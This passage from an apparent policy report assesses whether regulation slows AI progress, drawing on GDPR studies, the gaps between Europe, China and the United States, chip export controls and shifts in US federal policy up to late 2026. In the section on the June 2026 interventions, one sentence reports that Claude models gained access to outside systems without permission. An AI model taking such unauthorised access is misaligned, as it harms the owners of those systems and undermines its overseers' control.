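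Manufacturers cut their storage most, by 0.40 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.25 for software firms and 0.18 for services. This is also odd, because one would expect a law on personal data to affect software firms more than factories. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers need data less, or have simpler systems and comply by keeping less data. Both explanations are possible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result.

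Demirer and colleagues also estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22%. Data makes up a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.62% for software firms, 0.16% for services and 0.08% for manufacturers. The increase still comes to €18.1 billion a year across the EU firms in those industries.

The 22% estimate is less certain than the fall in storage because it depends on firms having cut data more than computing. In the main analysis, the ratio of data to computing fell by about 13%. Without the group trends, it fell by 3.5%, with a standard error of 2.9 points, so the change was not distinguishable from zero. Martin and von Grafenstein reject the estimate altogether. They point out that the GDPR regulates the processing of data, which includes computing, and see no reason for it to make storage more expensive relative to computing.

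### Apps that disappeared

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimate that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

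Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, object that the study has no control condition and lacks a key variable, so it probably overestimates the exits. Without a comparison group, the GDPR's effect cannot be separated from everything else that happened on the Play Store in 2018. Martin and von Grafenstein note that Google had changed its review process and was deliberately removing low-quality apps. Apple's App Store lost no comparable share of its apps, although the GDPR applied there too. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue, so most developers had little reason to withdraw their apps worldwide to avoid a European law. The GDPR may well have discouraged some new apps, but it is unlikely to have removed a third of the existing ones.

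### Venture investment

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in young European technology companies with investment in the United States and the rest of the world. After the law took effect in May 2018, European companies closed fewer deals and raised less money relative to companies elsewhere. The effect was strongest for companies that were new, relied on data or sold to consumers. The effect was much weaker between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start date, which suggests that investors responded more to enforcement than to the announcement.

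The first version of the study found 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. ITIF (2018), a Washington technology policy think tank, announced that venture capital for EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent". It seems to have multiplied the two results, since 0.824 × 0.604 is 0.498. But both results were relative to other regions, and the study's direct estimate of the fall in total funding was $3.38 million on an average of $23.18 million, or about 15%. Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, according to Martin and von Grafenstein, though more slowly than it might have. Based on later papers, they put the relative fall in monthly deals at 22–25%.

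American investors account for much of the change. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues found that American investors made fewer investments in the EU and favoured companies closer to home, but partly made up for this by joining deals that European investors led. If an American investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, Europe loses a deal and the comparison group gains one, so the measured gap counts the decision twice.

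### From radical to incremental products

*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) uses a survey of German firms covering 2011 to 2020. Practically every German firm has to comply with the GDPR, so there was no unregulated group to study. The paper instead compares firms whose managers said data protection law had affected their innovation, for better or worse, with similar firms whose managers said it had not.

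In the affected firms, sales from incremental innovations (new to the firm but not to the market) rose by 1.8 percentage points, while sales from radical innovations (new to the market) fell by 0.9 points. Total innovation output did not change significantly. The researchers think firms reorganised their data to comply with the law and found ways to improve existing products, but had fewer resources left for entirely new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms rebuilt old products to make them legal and the survey counted the results as innovations. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen add that uncertainty about how to comply may have made firms more cautious.

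This study comes closer than any other GDPR study to measuring whether regulation holds back the best available technology, but managers effectively decided whether their own firms counted as affected, and a manager whose product failed might blame the law. The conclusions also changed between versions. The discussion paper by Rammer, Blind and Niebel (2022), *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation*, reported that the GDPR had stimulated additional innovation and that larger, older firms gained more from incremental products. The published article finds that total innovation did not change and that small and young firms drove the shift.

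### Effects that shrank or faded

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%.

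Martin and von Grafenstein report that the fall in supplier use had largely reversed by the end of 2018, although use of advertising suppliers was still about 6% lower. The comparison group is also weak, because many websites outside the EU changed their practices too. Blind and colleagues cite a study of more than 100,000 websites, most of which cut back on suppliers whether or not the GDPR applied to them.

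*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimated that the GDPR reduced profits by 8% and sales by 2%, an influential result that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen still cited in April 2026. The paper used the accounts of patenting firms in 61 countries. It measured each firm's exposure to the GDPR by the share of its industry's output that went to the EU, then checked whether more exposed firms did worse from 2018 onward. The 8% is the estimated effect at the average exposure of 6.5%. Small technology firms lost nearly twice as much profit, while large ones showed no significant loss. The 2% fall in sales was not statistically significant in several of the paper's own checks.

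The estimates shrank further in the journal article, Frey and Presidente (2024), *Privacy regulation and firm performance*. It excludes EU firms, because other European shocks could have affected them, and counts only sales to consumers as exposure. Across all industries in 31 countries, Frey and Presidente found no significant effect on profits or sales. In information and communication technology, profits were 2.1% lower for firms with high exposure, and sales were unchanged. The 2.1% and the earlier 8% aren't strictly comparable because the papers scale exposure differently, but the 8% is out of date. Frey and Presidente decline to call even the smaller effect causal.

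The effect on profits appeared in 2017, as firms prepared for the law, and was no longer significant from 2019. One-off expenses rose but ordinary operating expenses did not, as one would expect if firms mostly paid once to replace their systems. Firms that bought digital services from Europe also spent more on research and filed more patents for privacy technology. Their total number of patents didn't change, so some of that effort probably replaced work on other inventions.

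### The 2026 reassessment, and evidence from AI

Martin and von Grafenstein expected a modest effect and had planned to call their review "Much Ado about Little?" They concluded instead that the GDPR is significantly harming European innovation, even though they reject the headline findings on both apps and cloud storage. Their conclusion relies heavily on surveys. In every survey since 2020 by the German industry association Bitkom, at least 56% of responding companies said the GDPR had made innovation projects fail, or stopped them from starting, in the previous year. Only 14% said so in 2019, which suggests that some harms grew while the costs in company accounts faded. But the surveys can't measure the value of the abandoned projects, and companies that dislike a law may be more likely to answer surveys about it.

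The evidence on AI is thinner and points both ways. In 2024, 52% of Bitkom's respondents said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, while a survey by the research institute ZEW found that 24% of firms in the German information economy said so. Martin and von Grafenstein also cite a patent study, running to 2021, which found that European companies filed 1.5% fewer patents for data-intensive AI, 1.6% more for methods that need less data, and 1.1% fewer AI patents in total. A study of eleven large American financial companies found that those with more European business invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to organize their data. That sample is very small, and the companies could still use their American data under looser rules.

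### What carries over to frontier AI

Some of these mechanisms would also apply under AI rules. A lab has to set up compliance systems whatever its size, as firms did in 2018. AI laws also contain vague standards, and Martin and von Grafenstein think legal uncertainty and perceived prohibitions blocked more uses of data than higher costs did. A paper on the website of the law firm Clifford Chance argues that the GDPR's effects depend as much on how authorities enforce it as on its content. The GDPR also directly limits the use of personal data, which AI developers need, and this has delayed some AI launches in Europe.

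However, the firms in these studies are very different from frontier labs. Most are small or medium-sized and have little room for new costs, while the leading labs are few, rich and mostly outside the EU. Demirer and colleagues excluded multinational companies. The estimated harm was also smaller for firms that more closely resemble frontier labs. Among the firms Demirer and colleagues kept, larger ones and those that used more computing faced smaller cost increases, and Chen and colleagues found no significant effect on large technology companies.

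The studies also measure averages and totals, whereas the frontier depends on the single best model. Suppose the quality of new apps follows a bell curve. The best of 1,000 apps would on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.04 for the best of 500. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps fell by half, which would barely lower the quality of the best one if the law deterred good and bad developers equally. The effect could be larger if the law drove out the developers with the most ambitious ideas, and the German evidence on radical products is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

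The GDPR has been in force for almost the whole history of large language models. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, a few weeks after the law took effect. Progress since then shows that frontier AI can advance quickly with a strict privacy law in one large market, though it might have advanced faster without the law.

One can apply the GDPR results to the hypothetical lab that earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe, and spends $30 billion on research computing. If an AI law raised the lab's costs by the 0.62% that Demirer and colleagues found for software firms, and the lab cut its research resources by the same percentage, it would lose about one day of progress a year. This estimate assumes, as before, that a 1% loss of research resources slows progress by 0.5%.

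Losing European sales could cost somewhat more. Quan (2023), in *Tracing Out International Data Flow*, found that the EU's share of sales at data-intensive American firms fell by 8% after the GDPR. For the hypothetical lab, the EU's share of revenue would fall from 20% to 18.4%, a loss of about $1 billion. If the lab cut its spending on research computing by that full amount, it would lose about six days of progress a year.

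Applying the 23% fall in storage to training data gives a far longer delay. A lab that lost 23% of its training text would need about seven and a half months to make up the difference if its supply grew by half each year. But the firms in the cloud study were storing their own business records, while labs train largely on public text and can partly replace it with synthetic data. An analyst can therefore get a delay of one day or more than half a year from the same study, depending on which result she applies to AI labs.

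### What the record can predict

The GDPR record is most useful for predicting what AI rules would do to smaller companies in the regulated market. If the EU enforced broad, unclear duties on a large number of AI developers, young European companies would likely raise less money from abroad, and small firms would likely lose more profit than large ones. Much of the direct cost would probably come shortly before and after the rules took effect. Some firms would make money by selling compliance tools, though Martin and von Grafenstein note that much of the privacy software industry developed in America.

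These predictions apply less well to the American state laws, which mostly require reports from a handful of companies that can ask the regulator questions directly. The GDPR restricts how almost every firm may use personal data, a basic input. A closer parallel would be an AI law that limited training data or a lab's use of its own models, and even then the size of the effect would depend on how easily the lab could find a substitute.

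None of the studies estimates when any frontier capability would have arrived without the GDPR. The strongest connection to frontier progress is indirect. If the law stopped a European start-up from becoming a leading lab, the world may have lost that lab's discoveries, but a study of average firms can't identify such a start-up.

The EU may soon provide a second test of the GDPR's effects. It is negotiating changes to its data rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, and Paal expects the final talks between EU institutions in early 2027 (*Reformimpulse für den EU-Regulierungsrahmen*, 2026). If the changes loosen the GDPR, researchers can check whether investment and data use recover relative to the United States. The data from 2018 alone may never be enough to show whether the law caused at least part of the original gap, but a recovery would be good evidence that it did.

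## Comparing Europe and China with the United States

The GDPR studies compare firms, but public debate more often compares whole countries. A popular argument holds that Europe has few frontier labs because it regulates so much, while the United States regulates lightly and leads. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note that people often blame strict regulation for Europe's roughly 5% share of the world's AI computing capacity. China does not fit this argument well, because companies there must pass a government review before they launch a chatbot, yet Chinese labs are only months behind the American ones.

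### Europe's labs and computers

Europe's leading developer of general-purpose models is the French company Mistral. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) estimates that Mistral's most advanced model was 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones. It counts three notable European models in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. The European figure leaves out Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner.

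The same study puts the US share of global AI computing performance at about 75%, China's at 14% and the EU's at nearly 5%. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines. But even if the EU's true share were double this estimate, the US share would probably still be several times larger.

In July 2026 the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for models, published the conclusions of an expert forum on how Europe could catch up (*AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, including European developers, investors and academics. They called computing infrastructure and the energy to power it the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also asked for more growth capital, better ways to attract and keep talent, and legal certainty about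 training data. Their legal concerns were about copyright and data protection, and the Office's summary doesn't list the AI Act as a barrier. Experts may have been reluctant to criticise the Act at a forum hosted by its enforcer, although the Office says the report is not the Commission's official position.

### Whether the gap came before the rules

Much of Europe's disadvantage is older than the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024. Negele and colleagues cite a finding that 30% of European unicorns (start-ups worth over $1 billion) moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States for funding. The Act can't have caused this trend, which began more than a decade before anyone proposed it. In 2022, only about 8% of the world's top AI researchers worked in continental Europe, while most worked in American organisations.

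The Act could still have widened the gap before it applied, because investors may have expected strict rules from April 2021, when the Commission proposed it. Their response to the GDPR suggests this effect was small, since venture investment fell much less between that law's adoption and its start date than afterwards.

The AI Act also covers American labs that sell in Europe, so OpenAI can't sell a model in Paris under looser rules than Mistral. European labs are still more exposed to the Act, because more of their customers are in Europe and they can't easily skip that market.

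The GDPR is a better candidate, because it has applied since 2018. EU start-ups received about 6% of the money invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024. Studies of venture capital after the GDPR found a relative fall of 22–25% in European deals. If the law also reduced AI funding by a quarter, the EU's share would have been about 8% without it, which would still have left most of the gap with the United States.

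Google DeepMind builds frontier models in London, where most of the GDPR still applies, using money and chips from its American parent. This suggests that a European lab can work at the frontier under strict privacy rules if someone pays for the computing.

### Capital, energy and permits

The 6% share came to roughly $2.1 billion in six months, divided among all the EU's AI start-ups. The Future Society estimated that the chips needed to train a 10^26 FLOP model would cost €1.36 billion. If those start-ups had pooled the money, they could have equipped one lab to train such a model, with little left for salaries. Europe also has less long-term capital to draw on. EU pension assets were about 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States.

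Europe's higher electricity price alone explains little of the fifteenfold difference in capacity between it and the United States. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre costs $1 billion a year in chips and buildings. Running constantly, it uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, which cost about $70 million at an American price of $80 each. Negele and colleagues report that industrial electricity cost 158% more in Europe than in the United States in 2023, which would raise the bill to $181 million. The total cost, including chips and buildings, would be only about 10% higher in Europe.

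Delays in building data centres probably matter more. Approval for a new data centre in Europe takes about 48 months on average, and bottlenecks between national grids make it harder to supply a large site with power. A company that applied for a permit when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would typically still be waiting in December 2026.

Europe's market and workforce are also fragmented. Several EU countries have more AI experts per person than the United States or China, but these experts are spread among many small centres, and many of the strongest researchers leave for American companies. A start-up expanding across Europe has to deal with different national legal systems.

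Permits and national company laws are also regulation, so the claim that Europe is over-regulated in general is much stronger than the claim that AI law is to blame. The two claims call for different remedies, because repealing the AI Act would not speed up grid connections.

### China's review before launch

A technical standard published in early 2024 sets out the tests developers should run for the filing under China's Interim Measures. They draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Developers also sample each source of training data and should reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Much of this testing concerns politics, discrimination and other unwanted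 content.

The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 302 services had completed the filing process by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The process was therefore not closing the market, although these figures leave out companies that failed or gave up. The official lists show when each service completed its filing but not when the company applied, so outsiders can't work out the typical wait.

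Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and let invited users try it, but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, about two weeks after the Measures took effect. The review could have delayed the public launch by at most five and a half months, and probably delayed it by less, because Baidu kept improving the model during that time. The Measures did not stop its engineers from using the model or training the next one.

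Officials relaxed the rules before they took effect. A draft from April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Under the final text, providers should take effective measures to improve accuracy. The text of China's 2021 data protection law resembles the GDPR, but Negele and colleagues write that Chinese AI companies face lighter scrutiny under it than foreign competitors do, and that they benefit from data-sharing arranged by the state.

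No study appears to have measured how much the filing system delays Chinese models. The best-known complaint from a Chinese developer is about the embargo on advanced chips, not the filing system. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo.

### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Most estimates of the gap compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, because China's leading labs publish their weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a public closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing lab Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.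 The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

This measure depends on the date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one each day until a better open-weight model appears.

It also depends on the test:

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index and 4.4 months on METR's time horizon.
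- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be more reliable. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which further complicates the comparison.

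The gap between China and the United States seems to have narrowed since China introduced its rules. Negele and colleagues cite estimates of more than a year in 2022 and three to six months in 2025. This makes it hard to argue that the rules severely held back Chinese labs, though it doesn't show that they helped.

Among open-weight models alone, China is ahead of the United States. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This comparison leaves out the strongest American labs, which keep their weights private, so it isn't evidence that light regulation held Amazon back.

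### What followers learn from leaders

China's success is weaker evidence about the effect of its rules because a lab that is behind can learn from the leaders. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. These documents describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones, partly to make up for scarce chips.

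ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Fable 5 had been publicly available for about three weeks at most when K3 appeared, so even if Kratsios is right, Fable's answers probably influenced only the last stage of training.

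Copying might therefore hide a real slowdown that regulation causes in Chinese labs. If filing and content tests took up a tenth of a lab's research time, distillation could save more time than that, and the lab would still be close behind the frontier. The same rules might slow a Chinese lab more if it reached the frontier and had to find every improvement itself. Chinese labs have so far followed closely under these rules, so their record doesn't show whether a lab could lead under them.

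Open releases also make release delays hard to detect. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a lab could probably publish its weights for foreign developers while its Chinese chatbot was still under review. Raschka's dates would then show no delay. Open weights can also let users outside China get around their own countries' rules. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, but Italians could still download the model.

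Chinese labs may publish their weights partly because they lack chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that publishing the weights of K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, could spread it far beyond the company's own computing infrastructure. If so, US export policy has affected how Chinese models reach the public as well as how labs train them.

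### Restricting chips

A lab can often satisfy a content rule late in development by retraining the model to refuse certain questions or by adding a filter. A chip shortage is harder to work around, because the lab uses chips for every experiment and training run. Export controls are therefore the clearest example of a government restricting an input to AI development, though the United States applies them to a rival country's labs.

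The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China has struggled to make its own, partly because the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Negele and colleagues say such restrictions significantly slowed Chinese chipmaking.

Until recently, Chinese labs could rent chips that they weren't able to buy. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) explained that American law did not stop cloud providers from selling computing power to Chinese companies. Overseas Nvidia chips were reportedly crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Some restricted chips may also have reached China itself. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal, reported by Bloomberg, for 32 servers with banned chips, although Moonshot disputes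 the documents.

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the rentals. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), anyone supplying American chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if the centre provides companies from China or other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. That is very little for a frontier lab. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A lab could rent just under the limit in several places, but distant data centres are hard to combine for a single training run.

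The rule affected Moonshot before it took effect. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company abandoned the contract, which was in Indonesia, the week the US announced the rule. At late-November rental prices of about $7.19 an hour per chip, $150 million would have paid for about 2,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year.

The best evidence of an effect on development comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People familiar with the matter said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The new rule could also delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, from its planned November release into 2027.

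A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's average distance from the frontier even if each new model were as close to it at release as the last. Suppose every major release is 64 days behind when it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows to about 246 days before the next model arrives and averages about five months, compared with an average of about eight months if releases are a year apart. Other Chinese labs' releases would fill some of the gap.

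These reports warrant caution because the sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's longer interval is an expectation about a complete loss of access, which has not happened. One source also attributed some of GLM-5.5's delay to American labs' better safeguards against distillation, which were working before the new rule existed. Chinese labs are also adapting. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

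If the reports are right, the chip controls are delaying development at particular labs for longer than any AI safety law is known to have done. The controls don't necessarily delay the frontier, because the labs that lose the chips are behind it. They could even speed it up slightly, since The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace their Chinese ones.

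### What three jurisdictions can show

The table compares Europe and China with the United States. The row on researchers gives the share of the world's top AI researchers who worked in each place in 2022. The European figures for models and researchers include countries outside the EU.

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing performance | 75% | 14% | 5% (EU) |
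| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3, without Google DeepMind |
| Top researchers | Majority | 12% | 8% on the continent |
| Government review before a public launch | Not required by statute | Required in practice | Not required |
| Distance behind the best public models | None | About 3 months in December 2026 | 6–12 months in 2025 |

China has both strict AI rules and strong labs, so strict rules do not always prevent strong labs. A critic could fairly object that China is strict about what chatbots say but lenient with its own companies in other respects. That objection implies that the kind of rule and the way officials enforce it matter more than the number of rules.

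Comparing the three places can't measure how much regulation slows AI progress. They rank in the same order on computing power, notable models and top researchers as they do on the capability of their best models, but with only three places, any factor has a one in six chance of matching that order by luck. Whether regulation matches depends on how it is ranked. China is the strictest if only review before launch counts, which breaks the pattern, while Europe is arguably the strictest if privacy law and the AI Act count, which perfectly fits the popular argument that regulation slows progress. A statistical model with a starting level and any two causes would fit all three places exactly, leaving no data to test it.

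A change of rules within one country, such as the November chip rule, is more informative than differences among three. Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, so K4 would follow in early 2027 on Moonshot's usual schedule. Cornelißen reports that doubling the interval between releases would delay it to the middle of that year. If K4 arrives on the usual schedule, the rule will have had less effect than Moonshot feared. If it comes late, researchers will still have to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing American models' answers, because *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* in The Information describes both happening at once.

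## US policy before and after changes of administration

The United States has changed its federal AI policy several times since 2023, under two presidents with opposite aims. If federal rules slow frontier AI development, progress or investment should have picked up when President Trump lifted President Biden's rules, and slowed when the Trump administration began to intervene in June 2026. The test is rough, mainly because few of the changes altered what the law required of AI labs.

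### From the 2023 order to the Accord

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main requirement for frontier labs relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, the security of the model weights and the results of safety tests. They did not need permission to train. The department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized them.

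Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which left almost no federal duties on frontier models. His AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended that agencies remove rules that hinder AI, speed up permits for data centres and consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money. The plan placed no duties on the labs.

That left state laws, which Congress can override with a federal statute (known as preemption). Opponents of state AI laws tried this twice in 2025. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. An attempt to add a ban to the annual defence bill also failed. In December Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, its tools are a task force to challenge the laws,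 a federal review of them, and a threat to withhold broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and California's S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January as planned.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried again in June 2026. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) adds that the draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law. Overriding the present state laws would probably do little to speed up progress, since their paperwork seems to set a leading lab back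 by only hours a year. Preemption would matter more if it stopped a state from passing a law like S.B. 1047.

That same month the administration began to control models case by case. It set up voluntary pre-release testing, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Congress had no part in this. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

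On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it acknowledges that laws might one day codify the measures. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

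A company that took the Accord seriously might still slow down, because monitoring uses computing power and a board that received a bad audit could halt a training run. But the Accord can't explain the best-documented halt so far, because OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models nine days before the signing.

### The midterms and the bills in play

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). They take control in January 2027. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, describes their plans. Trahan intends to push a bill requiring independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and another clarifying when companies are liable for harm. Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, wants to protect consumers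 from the energy costs of data centres. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to oversee AI.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and can veto any bill. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

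Hashim, writing in the excitement of a landslide, nevertheless expects Congress to pass a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models in the first few months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that people underestimate the chance of legislation. Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year, and a crisis could win over Republicans. Lorica (2026), who admits to being cautious about new regulation, was more doubtful the day before the vote. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, he wrote that the proposals he surveyed might struggle to become law, though some could become litmus tests in the 2028 Democratic primary.

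### A rough before-and-after test

The table sets each change in policy beside what happened to frontier models at about the same time.

| Change | Binding federal duty on labs | Frontier models around that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: Biden's order | Reports on runs above 10^26 FLOP | From April 2024 the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year, up from 8 |
| January 2025: revocation | None | The best score went on rising about 15 points a year until August |
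| December 2025: order against state laws | None | Anthropic's models had been improving faster since about October |
| June 2026: case-by-case control | Licence for foreigners to use two models, for 18 days | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were both out by the end of September |
| September 2026: the Accord | None | Fable 5.2 set a new record in November |
| November 2026: midterms | None yet | Too early to tell |

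The sharpest acceleration in Epoch's index came while Biden's order was in force, and nothing similar happened when Trump revoked it. The rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning is a likelier cause of the acceleration than the order's reporting requirement.

The revocation removed only a small burden. The Commerce Department expected the quarterly reports to take each company 333 hours a year, or 0.017% of the roughly two million hours that a lab with 1,000 employees works. On the earlier assumption that 1% more resources speeds up progress by 0.5%, dropping the reports would add about 45 minutes of progress a year, far too little to detect. The reporting duty doesn't seem to have deterred anyone either, since Grok-3 crossed the threshold and xAI must have done most of its training while the order still applied.

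On 21 January 2025, one day after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. The revocation probably did not cause this apparent jump in investment. A project of that size would have been planned earlier, and construction at its first site in Texas had begun in 2024, under Biden.

The June 2026 interventions are a better test, because the letter to Anthropic was binding and sudden. Fable 5.1 was out by 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5, compared with 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Subtracting the 19 days when Fable 5 was off the market leaves 65, which is consistent with the order having delayed the next release, but one pair of intervals can't establish that. Anthropic was also dealing with several cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems without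 permission. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 followed GPT-5.5 Pro by 77 days, and GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 by 82 days at most.

Training plans are mostly secret. The clearest public sign is that Anthropic still intends to begin pretraining a larger model in January 2027, when the new Congress meets.

### Why uncertainty can delay investment

Possible future rules could affect the labs more than the few adopted so far, because a company that can't recover the cost of a data centre once it is built may gain by waiting to see what the law will be.

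Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. It will be worth $14 billion if the rules stay light and $4 billion if Congress passes strict ones, and the company puts the chance of light rules at 70%. If it builds now, its expected profit in billions of dollars is

0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 4 − 10 = 1.

If it waits a year for Congress to decide, it will build only under light rules. Discounting the result by 10% for the year's wait, its expected profit is

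0.7 × (14 − 10) / 1.1 ≈ 2.5.

The company therefore waits, although building now would make money on average. It loses the year even if Congress never passes anything.

A frontier lab has a strong reason not to wait, because its rivals may go ahead. If losing customers to a competitor during a year's delay cut the data centre's value under light rules from $14 billion to $11 billion, waiting would be worth only about $0.6 billion, and the company would build at once. Uncertainty should therefore delay a cautious property developer more than a lab in a race, unless every lab faces the same uncertainty and expects the others to wait too.

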